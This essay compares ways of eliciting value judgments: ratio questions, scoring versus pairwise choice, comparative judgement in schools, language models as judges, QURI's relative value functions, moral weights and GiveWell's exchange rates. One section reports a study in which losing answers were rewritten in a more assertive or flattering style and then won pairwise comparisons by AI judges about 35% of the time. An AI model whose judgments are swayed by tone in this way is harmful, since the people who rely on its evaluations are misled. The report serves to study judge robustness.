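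Taking logarithms turns m into a constant added to each of the juror's answers. This makes the differences between jurors much smaller but does not remove them. Ranking each juror's answers removes them but loses the size of the gaps between answers. Dividing one of a juror's awards by another would remove m and keep their relative sizes. The researchers did not report this calculation, but agreement on ratios would presumably have been somewhat better than the 42% for logarithms.

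This supports the case for ratio questions because it shows that people's open-ended numbers can contain a good deal of shared information about relative size, and that they agree poorly partly because people have no common reference item. A funder who asks several people "how many dollars is this report worth?" gives them the same task the jurors had, whereas asking "how many times as valuable is it as this other report?" gives everyone the same unit.

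But a common reference item would not fix every difference between judges. If one juror calls a case 3 times as bad as the reference and another calls it 9 times as bad, the second is using a more stretched scale, not just a different unit, and dividing by the reference leaves the stretch in place. Even on a logarithmic scale, dollar amounts did no better than the simple punishment rating. If the goal is only to agree on which cases are worse, a 7-point scale seems to be enough.

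Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, also warn against taking too much comfort from logarithms, since defendants pay in dollars. Two awards that differ by a factor of 10 can look close on a logarithmic scale, but the larger one may bankrupt the company. A foundation that turns ratios into grants faces the same problem, because it also pays in dollars. The paper, which draws on the same study and acknowledges funding from Exxon, suggests giving jurors a list of standard cases and asking where the new case ranks among them. A formula based on the views of the whole population or of experts would then convert that rank into dollars. Comparing cases would also help with a smaller problem of bounded scales, which is that people tend to place a case near the midpoint when they see it on its own.

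### When choosing beats scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that binary choices may contain less error than scores if people don't choose by scoring both items in their heads and comparing the results. If they do choose that way, the scores must contain at least as much information as the choice, because they also show which item is better.

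The researchers ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, they randomly split 100 people between two versions of the same task. One group gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. The other group saw items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then converted the first group's numbers into choices between pairs, to compare how often each group put two items in the wrong order.

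| Task | Errors when choosing | Errors when scoring | Median time choosing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
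| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Choosing led to fewer errors than scoring in every task. The gain was large for distances, where the order of people's estimates was little better than chance, and tiny for taglines. The last two tasks are the closest to judging research, and their gains were only 5 and 2 percentage points. They have no correct answers, so "errors" there means disagreement between people. Scoring took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as choosing, measured over the whole task rather than per answer.

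A choice that is more often right still says less than a number does. To compare the two, Shah and colleagues work out how accurately one can estimate the true values of d items from n answers. With scores, each item gets n/d answers. If each answer has noise with standard deviation σ, averaging gives an expected squared error per item of

σ² · d/n

When choices follow Thurstone's model, the error is also proportional to σ² · d/n, where σ is now the noise in a comparison. Collecting more answers therefore reduces the error of both methods by the same proportion, and comparisons are more accurate when their noise is low enough compared with the noise in scores.

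The theorem shows only roughly how low the noise in choices must be for them to beat scores, because its upper and lower limits on the error from choices are very far apart. Its constants imply that choices are certain to be more accurate only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores, and certain to be less accurate only if it is more than about 70 times as large. Almost any real case will fall in between. The practical advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and see which does better. A funder has no such items and would have to settle for checking whether judges agree.

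For three of the tasks, the researchers also estimated the values of all the items from the answers of five people at a time. For distances, choices gave about half the squared error that scores did (0.17 against 0.33). They were slightly better for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51) and no better for spelling mistakes (0.36 against 0.35). Choices ranked the items better in all three tasks. But the researchers rescaled each set of estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the error. This was necessary because choices have no unit or zero, but it also removed any advantage scores had from giving the right number of miles between two cities.

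### Reliability in school marking

Schools have used binary choices to mark essays, a method called comparative judgement. Teachers see two essays at a time and say which is better, and software fits a Bradley-Terry strength to each essay. Supporters have reported reliabilities above 0.9, where 1 would mean no error, and these compare very well with the reliability of ordinary essay marking.

The dispute is about what these figures mean. The usual measure, called scale separation reliability, is

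1 − (average squared standard error of the fitted values) / (variance of the fitted values)

so it rises when the essays spread out along the scale. Some software is adaptive. It pairs essays that have done about equally well so far, because a close contest should be more informative. In 2015 the assessment researcher Tom Bramley used simulations to argue that this can inflate the figure, even when the judges choose at random.

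Pairing winners with winners and losers with losers can raise the reliability figure even when there is no difference in quality to detect. Suppose that 16 essays are equally good and the judges decide each contest by tossing a coin. After four rounds, one essay has won all four of its contests, the last three against essays that had never lost before. The model counts these as wins over strong opponents and places the essay far above the rest. It places the bottom essay far below, because that essay lost to others that had also been losing. The scores are now widely spread, so the reliability formula gives a higher figure than it would if the software had chosen opponents at random.

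It is safer to pair the essays at random, or to split the judges into two groups and check whether both produce the same order. The number of readings also affects reliability. If every essay appears in ten comparisons, teachers look at it ten times, whereas a traditional marker might read it once. Ten independent marks would also be much more reliable than one. A high reliability figure for comparative judgement may therefore be due more to the number of readings than to any advantage of choosing between essays.

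### AI judges and the appeal of a confident tone

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other language models, because this is much cheaper than asking people. AI judges are convenient for testing choices against scores because they can make thousands of judgments of each kind. But their errors may not resemble human ones, and most of the published tests used models that are now old.

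Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that pairwise choices were easier to manipulate than absolute scores. They took pairs of answers, noted which answer in each pair a judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, complicated or flattering style without changing its content. When four AI judges compared the answers again, the rewritten answer won about 35% of the time. When the judges instead scored each answer from 1 to 7, the order changed about 9% of the time.

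In a second test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. The judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When asked to choose one or declare a tie, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases.

The scores in this study separated good answers from bad ones. Their stability therefore can't be due only to a failure to discriminate, as it would be for a judge that gave every answer a 6. When an answer broke some of the instructions but sounded confident, the judges still scored it below an answer that followed them all, but they often didn't rank it lower when choosing between the two.

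Comparing two items draws attention to whatever differs between them. This helps with Hsee's dictionaries, where the difference is 10,000 entries that a buyer would otherwise ignore, but it is harmful when the items differ mainly in tone. Reviewers who compare research reports side by side may likewise notice which is better written before they notice which is more important.

### How stable is a verdict?

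In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and also score every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the choices disagreed with the judge's majority verdict, and for about a quarter of the questions more than 20% did. A comparison had to be repeated 11 times, on average, for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

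The scores were also noisy. About 45% of their variation was random, and a single score had a margin of error of ±1.2 points. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so scoring each answer once would rarely have shown which was better.

Yagubyan concludes that forced choices make tiny differences look decisive. That criticism is fair when someone asks once and reports a winner. But the answers in this study were deliberately close in quality, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge's choice between nearly equal answers will vary. The errors that repetition can't remove are more worrying. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and the two judges disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions.

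Changes in wording also affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5 using a written description of each score. Listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1, instead of from 1 up to 5, changed 20% to 24% of the scores. Adding an example of an answer that deserved a 5 changed about 45%. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since earlier work found that such examples make AI judges more accurate. Either way, an "absolute" score seems to depend heavily on what the judge has to compare the item with.

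### Choosing the reference item

Comparing every item with every other takes too many comparisons when there are many items, so many tests of language models compare each model with a single reference model, called an anchor. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, in theory, comparing everything with one central item is as accurate, up to a constant factor, as spreading the same number of binary choices over all pairs.

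The constant factor can matter, however. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried each of 22 language models as the anchor, the model that all the others are compared with, and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the one from comparing all pairs. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With one AI judge, the best anchor was a middling model, with a tau of 0.96, and the worst was the strongest model, o3, with 0.82.

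The model o3 is a less informative anchor than some others because it beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 test questions. When two models both lose to the anchor, the result doesn't show which of them is better. A weak anchor has the same problem, because nearly every model beats it. Detecting that one model beats another 55% of the time would take about 1,370 questions with o3 as the anchor, but about 1,010 with the most informative anchor.

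Ratio judgments should suffer less from this. Two reports that both lose to *Superintelligence* look the same in a list of choices, but a judge could say one is worth a tenth as much as the book and the other a hundredth. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* also analyses noisy answers that give the size of a difference, as the logarithm of a ratio does. Accuracy then depends on the noise and on which pairs the judge compares, but not on how far apart the items are. In practice, people's answers get less repeatable as ratios grow, so a reference item of middling value is still a sensible choice.

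Comparisons are more informative when judges indicate even roughly how much better one answer is. The AI judges in the anchor study could rate an answer as slightly or clearly better. In a simulation with an average anchor, a statistical test that used these grades needed about 930 questions to detect the 55% advantage, while one that ignored them needed about 1,140.

### Better order or better placement?

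The study closest to a funder's problem is Huang and Zhou's *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (October 2026). They had AI judges assess papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and compared the results with human reviewers' average scores. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers, scored each paper from 1 to 10, and separately chose the better paper in 1,160 pairs. Huang and Zhou turned the choices into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess and raises a paper's rating each time it wins a comparison.

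At first, the comparisons seemed far more useful than the direct scores. Of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, the comparisons also put 66% below 6, while the direct scores put only 4% there. When scoring directly, the judge gave nearly every paper between 6 and 8, so using 6 as the cut-off would have meant accepting almost all of them.

But the two methods ranked the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.42 for direct scores and 0.41 for comparisons. The direct scores put the papers in a reasonable order, but their values were off. The comparisons did better partly because of rescaling, which is separate from comparing. Elo ratings have no natural range, so the researchers stretched them to run from 1 to 10, which automatically moved many papers below 6.

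To separate the two effects, they repeated the analysis on all 11,513 submissions that had scores and gave each method its own cut-off, so that each rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa for direct scores rose from 0.004 to 0.112, compared with 0.079 for comparisons, and direct scoring needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. When they gave both methods the same number of calls on the smaller set, and averaged five direct scores for each paper, the rank correlation for direct scores rose to 0.48, while comparisons stayed at 0.41.

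None of these results is good enough for making decisions. Even with adjusted cut-offs, no method was right more often than rejecting every paper. The Elo system is also not the best way to use the choices, because its ratings depend on the order of the contests. A Bradley-Terry fit might have done better. The pattern also did not hold for every model, as different methods did best with two other AI judges. Still, the study is a useful warning about earlier claims for comparison, because when scores bunch near the top of the scale, a method that spreads items out will look more accurate even if it captures no more information about them.

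Another result suggests that the main benefit may come from seeing several items together. When the judge scored papers in groups of five, the scores had a correlation of 0.38 with later citations, against 0.31 for comparisons and 0.24 for papers scored alone. Human reviewers did better, at 0.57. The sample was only 126 papers, but the result fits the experiments with dictionaries and jurors, where seeing a second item changed people's valuations even though they still gave absolute scores.

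Recalibration can fix a cut-off, but it can't turn scores into shares of a budget. The committee's scores of 8, 6 and 5 for reports A, B and C don't show how much more an 8 is worth than a 6, but a few ratio judgments could. If A is worth three times as much as B, and B twice as much as C, then each point from 6 to 8 multiplies a report's value by about 1.7, and the point from 5 to 6 doubles it. The committee could then score a long list of reports, several at a time, and make the harder ratio judgments only for the few pairs that set the scale.

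## What do ratios keep that a single unit of value loses?

The committee's ratios have been single numbers so far, but a member may be much more confident about the ratio of A to B than about the value of either report. If this member writes down a separate dollar estimate for each report, a later reader will see how unsure the member was about the dollar values but not how confident they were about the ratio. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) argues in *Relative value functions* that lists of values in a standard unit usually lose information in this way.

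### One unit or many

Standard units work well for similar items. For example, a health economist can compare two drugs in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Lists of very different items are harder to value in a single unit. QURI imagines valuing all research in "microdoom equivalents", where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. Estimates for global health papers would be almost meaningless in that unit.

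The estimator could instead use a hundred units, with exchange rates between them and rules about which unit applies to which items. But the units are hard to choose before making the estimates and laborious to change afterwards. Some items also don't fit in a single group. For example, BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) takes money and puts health at risk. Gooen's solution is to let every item serve as a unit for every other.

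### A dollar and five dollars

QURI supposes a 90% range of 0.001 to 100 quality-adjusted minutes of life for the value of $1 to an average person. The range is wide because incomes vary and nobody knows exactly how money turns into health. Five dollars should be worth about five times as much, or 0.005 to 500 minutes. Someone who sees only these two ranges can't tell that $5 is better than $1.

To see how large the error is, let x and y be the base-10 logarithms of the values of $1 and $5, and suppose that each follows a bell curve, so that the values themselves are "lognormal". Each range spans five orders of magnitude. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so the standard deviation is 2.5/1.645, or 1.52. The logarithm of the ratio is y − x, which has an average of 0.70 (the logarithm of 5) and a variance of

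Var(y − x) = σ_x² + σ_y² − 2r·σ_x·σ_y

where r is the correlation between x and y. This is the expression under the square root in Thurstone's law. If the estimates are independent, r is 0, the variance is 4.62 and the standard deviation is 2.15. One dollar is worth more than five whenever y − x is below 0. That is 0.33 standard deviations below the average, which gives a probability of 37%.

The two estimates actually share nearly all of their uncertainty, because each is a number of dollars multiplied by the same unknown number of minutes per dollar. Dividing one estimate by the other cancels the unknown, just as a juror's personal multiplier cancels between two of that juror's awards. QURI puts the ratio between 4.8 and 5, slightly below 5 because each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. Storing that range directly rules out the conclusion that $1 might be worth more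 than $5.

Storing the correlation would also work in principle, but it would need to be extremely precise.

| Correlation | Chance that $1 is worth more | 90% range for the ratio of $5 to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0015 to 17,000 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.4 to 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.06% | 2.2 to 11 |

A range as narrow as 4.8 to 5 requires a correlation of about 0.999994. Nobody could come up with that number by introspection, but almost anyone can say that $5 is worth slightly less than five times as much as $1.

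A funder who picks the option with the highest expected value may not need the correlation. If one range was calculated from the other, the average of the $5 range is five times that of the $1 range, whether or not the two are correlated. But when people guess wide ranges separately, the averages depend heavily on the upper ends. Lowering the top of the $5 range from 500 to 400 minutes, a change few estimators would notice, reduces its average from 5 times that of the $1 range to 3.5 times.

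The correlation also matters when people learn something new. If a study finds that $1 buys only 0.01 minutes, an estimator with two separate ranges might lower the first and leave the second unchanged. A funder who believes there is a 37% chance that $1 is better might pay for research into a question with an obvious answer.

### A table of ratios

QURI extends the example to four items: $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. Three estimates are enough to fill in a table in which each cell is the value of the row's item divided by the value of the column's item. The first is that $5 is worth 4.8 to 5 times as much as $1. The second is that the larger risk is 4.9 to 5 times as bad as the smaller one. The third is that the smaller risk is as bad as losing between $10 and $100,000.

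| | $1 | $5 | 0.001% chance of death | 0.005% chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | | | |
| $5 | 4.8 to 5 | 1 | | |
| 0.001% chance of death | −100,000 to −10 | −20,000 to −2 | 1 | |
| 0.005% chance of death | −500,000 to −50 | −100,000 to −10 | 4.9 to 5 | 1 |

The empty cells would contain the reciprocals. Comparisons between money and risk are uncertain by four orders of magnitude, but that doesn't affect comparisons of money with money or risk with risk. A conventional list of values in dollars contains only the first column.

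Nobody has to fill in such a table by hand. A relative value function is a program that takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values:

fn(item1, item2) → distribution

QURI's working example, written in its estimation language Squiggle, draws many random samples of each uncertain quantity and keeps them in order. If the 17th sample for the cost of the smaller risk is $8,000, the 17th sample for the larger risk is $8,000 times a number just under 5. When the program divides the larger risk's samples by the smaller risk's, pair by pair, the $8,000 cancels, leaving the number just under 5. Four lines of code, plus some standard supporting code, generate all 16 cells, and a fifth item needs only one more line. Gooen warns that this simple version would be too slow for very long lists because it calculates the value of every item.

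The function can also return more than one value. The one-value form gives the distribution of the quotient, which is easiest to show users. A two-value form gives matched samples of both items' values, like a ratio written as 5:8. A many-value form does the same for any number of items, so it can show how likely A is to be worth more than B and C together.

Even the many-value form assumes that values add up, but if two projects would do the same job, having both is worth little more than having one. Gooen suggests that a more ambitious function could compare whole sets of projects, for example projects 1, 2 and 7 with projects 5 and 6.

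### Can one column replace the table?

Some readers of the essay objected that the table is redundant, because dividing the entries of any one column by one another rebuilds a consistent table. This works for single numbers, such as the committee's 6, 2 and 1, but it can fail for ranges. With the 0.001% chance of death as the unit, the values of $1 and $5 are each uncertain by four orders of magnitude. Dividing one range by the other as if they were independent gives a ratio of about 0.007 to 3,300, instead of 4.8 to 5. Gooen replied that the division would work if people kept the correlations, but that they almost never do.

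A single unit of value loses nothing if the estimator stores the joint distribution, which shows how likely each combination of values is. Storing each item's range separately loses the correlation between their values. QURI's own program stores values in a single unit. Its first line sets $1 to 1, and every later line gives an item's value in dollars. The program preserves the ratio of $5 to $1 because it keeps matched samples, whether or not anyone requests that ratio.

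A table of separate ranges does contain information that one of its columns lacks. Let x₀ be the logarithm of the reference item's value. The covariance between items i and j, measured relative to the reference item, is

½ · [Var(xᵢ − x₀) + Var(xⱼ − x₀) − Var(xᵢ − xⱼ)]

The first two variances come from the reference item's column, and the third from the cell that compares i with j. If all the values are lognormal, the full table therefore determines the joint distribution, apart from the overall scale. For the 15 research documents, a column has 14 distributions and the table has 105.

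In practice, ratios let people enter correlations without having to think about them. Fifteen items have 105 correlations, but 14 ratios that link all the items are enough if the errors in those ratios are independent. The independence assumption can be wrong, because two ratios may both depend on the same guess about, say, how many people will be alive in 2100, but it is still easier to judge than a correlation of 0.999994. Ratios also help when several groups work separately. Each group can value its own projects, and one item shared by two groups is enough to link their value functions, at least approximately.

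People who fill in the table by hand can contradict themselves in the widths of their ranges as well as in the middles. Suppose a committee member gives 90% ranges of 2 to 4.5 for A to B and 1.5 to 2.7 for B to C. If the errors in the two ratios are independent, the range for A to C should be about 3.7 to 10. If the errors always go in the same direction, it widens to 3 to 12, and if they always offset each other, it narrows to 5.4 to 6.7. An answer of 1 to 36 has the right middle, 6, but is too wide to be consistent with the other two ranges under any correlation.

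### Does "$5" have a value?

Another objection is that an item's value depends on its context. Five dollars is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. A judge may associate $10 million with a government budget and saving a child's life with a clinic in a poor country, so the ratio between them could depend on which setting the judge imagines. If each item brings its own context, the ratio of A to B may not even be the reciprocal of the ratio of B to A.

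Gooen answers that estimators should define items precisely, and that ratios are often less sensitive to context than absolute values are. For almost anyone, $5 is worth close to 5 times as much as $1, but the ratio between the values of a dose of medicine and $1 depends more on context. The judge must also say what kind of value the ratio refers to. For example, QURI compares a party with a microCOVID, a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid-19. The ratio of their effects on overall welfare is very different from the ratio of their effects on infections.

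Averaging over contexts to get a single ratio can make each of two goods seem worth more than the other. Suppose a painkiller is worth 10 minutes to anyone, while $1 is worth 100 minutes to a poor person and 1 minute to a rich one. For a stranger who is equally likely to be poor or rich, $1 is worth either 10 painkillers or a tenth of one, which averages to 5.05 painkillers. But a painkiller is worth either $0.10 or $10, which averages to $5.05.

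### The two-envelope problem

This is a version of the two envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other envelope is equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, so on average it seems to contain 1.25 times as much, and you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, follows a common explanation and traces the mistake to using "the amount in my envelope" as the unit, since that amount differs between the two cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, yours contains $20 when switching halves it and $10 when switching doubles it. You are equally likely to lose $10 or gain $10, so on average switching makes no difference.

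The problem arises with any uncertain ratio. If R is positive and its value is uncertain, the average of R times the average of 1/R is always greater than 1. For a lognormal ratio, the average is the middle value multiplied by

exp(s²/2)

where s is the standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm, and the reciprocal has the same multiplier. In the example of $1 and $5 with independent estimates, the multiplier is about 210,000. On average, $5 is then worth about a million times as much as $1, and $1 is worth about 42,000 times as much as $5.

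Dividing the average values, instead of averaging the ratios, gives a sensible answer for the painkiller. A dollar is worth 50.5 minutes on average and a painkiller 10, so giving the stranger $1 is about five times as good as giving them a painkiller. But this calculation uses the values in minutes, which the ratios alone don't supply. In the table, $1 is worth either 10 painkillers or a tenth of one, with equal probability.

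| What varies from person to person | Minutes for $1 and for a painkiller, first case | Second case | Averages | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of $1 | 100 and 10 | 1 and 10 | 50.5 and 10 | 5.05 |
| The value of a painkiller | 10 and 1 | 10 and 100 | 10 and 50.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 30 and 3 | 3 and 30 | 16.5 and 16.5 | 1 |

In the second row, everyone has the same income but some people are in much more pain than others, so giving the painkiller is better. Shiller makes the same point about two charities. If an oracle reveals the ratio of their effectiveness, we still don't know whether to think better of one or worse of the other.

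Averaging ratios also leads to mistakes in ordinary budgeting. Suppose a $10,000 programme is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The average of the three possible costs per life is about $3,400. But a funder who paid for hundreds of such programmes would save about 100 lives per programme on average, at $100 per life. Shiller describes one person, Spencer, who should care about the average ratio, but few funders share his preferences. Spencer only wants to do well relative to Trish, so he would rather get $2 when she gets $1 than $500 when she gets $1,000.

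The geometric mean is only a partial remedy. It treats both directions alike, so 10 and 0.1 average to 1 and neither item comes out ahead. That matches the third row of the table but is wrong for the first two. If two judges answer 10 and 0.1 because both misjudge one fixed ratio, the best estimate is 1, which is why least squares on logarithms leads to geometric means. But if the ratio really is 10 for some people and 0.1 for others, these answers are not errors and should not cancel.

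Fitted values from a regression on logarithms need the same caution. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, the 95% interval for Gavin Leech's valuation of Shannon's paper runs from about 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference item, a paper about Goodhart's law. The middle of that interval on a log scale is about 4,500. Assuming a lognormal distribution, the average is about 20,000, but averaging the reciprocal ratio and then inverting it gives about 1,000. The averages differ because they depend on which paper is the reference item, while the middle value does not.

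The choice of unit also matters in QURI's example. If the value of $1 is fixed and the cost of a 0.001% chance of death is lognormal, with a 90% range from $10 to $100,000, the average cost is about $50,000. If the badness of the risk is fixed and the value of $1 varies instead, dividing that badness by the average value of $1 gives a cost of about $20. The program sets the value of $1 to 1 in every sample, so it uses the first approach, which gives $50,000.

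The two-value form requires care for the same reason. QURI treats 5:8 and 50:80 as equivalent, and they are if one multiplies every sample by the same factor. Multiplying different samples by different factors would also leave every ratio unchanged, but it could change the averages from those in one row of the painkiller table to those in another.

### Chickens, elephants and aliens

Choosing a unit is easy when everyone agrees on what has constant value. The hardest disputes are about moral weights, the importance of an animal's welfare relative to a human's. In 2018 Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy considered someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. If the human is the unit, the chicken's expected weight is 0.5%, so it is better to help 300,000 chickens than 1,000 humans. If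 the chicken is the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so it is better to help the humans almost regardless of the probabilities. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it. This was one reason to divide the organisation's money between worldviews instead of measuring all grants on one scale.

Brian Tomasik argues on the website Reducing Suffering that whether the problem has a solution depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human (an outdated figure that Tomasik keeps for simplicity). If every animal counts equally, helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human. If animals count in proportion to their neurons, it is half as good. If both views are equally likely, the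 two elephants are worth 1.25 times as much as the human on average, but the human is also worth 1.25 times as much as the two elephants on average.

Tomasik thinks the calculation is fine if the doubt is factual. Suppose that happiness just is the firing of certain neurons, and that scientists have measured it in humans but not yet in elephants. The human's value is then fixed at 1 and the elephants' expected value is 1.25, so the elephants take priority.

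If the doubt is moral, the two views are separate utility functions, and nothing determines their relative scale. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change what that view recommends. But when Tomasik does this to the view that counts neurons, the human's expected value becomes 500.5 and the elephants' 251. One could instead set the best outcome on each view to 1 and the worst to 0, which makes the two options equal here. Tomasik rejects that as a general rule, partly because it would tend to favour selfishness. It is easier to improve one's own life by a given fraction than to improve the lives of all animals by the same fraction. Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each view has some seats and the factions bargain over resources.

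Shiller defends a fixed human unit on behalf of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, whose Moral Weights Project estimated the welfare capacities of farmed animals. The project sets a human's capacity to 1 and non-existence to 0. Shiller argues that we know from experience how bad human pain feels, whatever theory turns out to explain it. Learning the true ratio of human to chicken suffering should therefore change only our estimate for the chicken, because it shouldn't make a migraine feel any better or worse. The project also assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, so its doubts about brain size and behaviour are factual.

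Critics replied that an alien could reason in the same way. If a human gives an alien a 25% chance of having a tenth as many neurons, a 50% chance of having the same number and a 25% chance of having ten times as many, the alien's expected weight is about 3 humans. An alien with the same uncertainty about humans would conclude that a human is worth about 3 aliens, and each would try to save the other. Michael St. Jules thinks this is less strange than it looks, because the human and the alien know different things, each having direct experience of only its own kind of welfare.

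Lukas Finnveden objects that such reasoning leads to predictable losses. People who had lost all memory of pleasure and pain would have no reason to favour either species, so they might pay a penny to switch their help from aliens to humans. After experiencing human life and fixing their unit to it, they would pay two pennies to switch back. Shiller answers that they must have had prior beliefs about how intense each kind of experience could be. If the only possibilities were 10 and 20, as with the envelopes, finding that human experience is 20 would show that alien experience is 10. Half and double can't remain equally likely whatever they discover, unless their beliefs favoured the alien from the start or gave every possible value a probability of zero. Finnveden accepts the logic but has never seen anyone state such beliefs and update them, and he takes this as a sign that the question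 isn't factual.

Shiller's defence seems sound if there is a fact about how much a chicken feels. It is weaker if the physical facts don't settle what counts as suffering, as Tomasik and others suspect, because classifying a chicken's states is then partly a moral choice. Fixing the unit to humans may not be enough, since people also disagree about how to weigh pain against unfulfilled wishes within a single human life.

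Vasco Grilo proposed using the geometric mean to average moral weights. Grilo's example assumes a 1 in 12 chance that a human matters 389 times as much as a chicken, the ratio of their neuron counts, and that otherwise a human matters about 3 times as much. The ordinary average gives the chicken a weight of 0.30 relative to a human if the human is the unit, but 0.03 if the chicken is. The geometric mean gives 0.22 either way. Shiller replied that no formula can be right given only this information, because the answer depends on whether a ratio of 389 would mean that humans matter more than we thought or that chickens matter less.

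A foundation comparing research reports faces a simpler version of this problem. If its members doubt the data in report A but not in report B, B is the natural unit. If they disagree about whether health or scientific knowledge matters more, neither report is a neutral unit, and it may be fairer to give each view its own share of the budget.

### Zero and negative values

Ratios cause further trouble when a value might be zero or negative. Suppose report A is certainly worth 10, while B is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1 because it might mislead policymakers. Both reports have positive expected value, 10 for A and 0.5 for B, and the ratio of these expected values is 20. But A is equally likely to be 5 times or −10 times as valuable as B, so the average ratio is −2.5, which wrongly suggests that one of the reports does harm on balance. If B can take any value in a range around zero, the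 average ratio may not exist, in which case the program's estimate won't converge however many samples it draws.

A single ratio also hides which item is better. A ratio of −2 could mean that A does good and B does harm, or the reverse. The two people who disagreed about clean meat would rank the projects in opposite orders despite agreeing on the ratio. The two-value form keeps both signs, so they could record their views as 3:1 and −3:−1. QURI notes that hiding the signs can be an advantage, since it lets people with opposite views work on the same estimates. That is useful for research, but a funder can't decide whether to pay for a project without knowing whether its value is positive or negative.

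Geometric means fail when values can be zero or negative. Negative numbers have no logarithm, and even a 1% chance that a value is exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, however large the other possible values are. Replacing zero with a tiny positive number doesn't help, because the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. In Karnofsky's example, if the chicken's weight is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the geometric mean is one in 10,000. Changing one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the geometric mean to one in 10 million, while the expected weight is about 0.5% either way.

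Health economists have the same difficulty when they divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit, because the benefit might be close to zero. Many of them therefore prefer to calculate the net benefit,

K · (extra health) − (extra cost)

where K is the amount they would pay for one unit of health. This can be zero or negative without causing any trouble, and its average is meaningful, but it requires a fixed exchange rate between health and money.

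The foundation could make a similar calculation by fixing the value of one report and stating the value of every other report, including any harm it might do, as a multiple of that. It would then add up the good and bad possibilities for each report before comparing any two.

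## Do ratio judgments about health, lives and money hold together?

The net-benefit formula requires a value for K, the amount worth paying for one unit of health, which is a ratio between health and money. A research foundation may be able to avoid choosing such a number, but a funder of programmes in poor countries can't, because it has to divide its money between programmes that prevent deaths from malaria and programmes that give people cash.

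### Nets or cash?

The nonprofit GiveWell, which recommends where to donate, calls its exchange rates moral weights. GiveWell (2025) uses doubling one person's consumption for one year as its reference item, with a value of 1, and values preventing the death of a child aged one to four at 127.

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), the grant should prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,120. For comparison, GiveWell (2026) estimates that cash for someone living on $2.15 a day produces about 0.003 units of value per dollar. So $4,120 buys

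- 1 × 127 = 127 units, if it pays for nets;
- 4,120 × 0.003 = 12.4 units, if it goes to poor people as cash.

Nets are therefore about 10 times as good as cash. GiveWell's fuller model gives about 16 times, and its current minimum for funding a programme is 6 times. Field studies can show how many deaths nets prevent and how much cash raises consumption, but the figure of 127 is a value judgment. If preventing deaths is the only benefit of nets, anyone who thinks preventing a child's death is worth less than 12 doublings of consumption should prefer cash.

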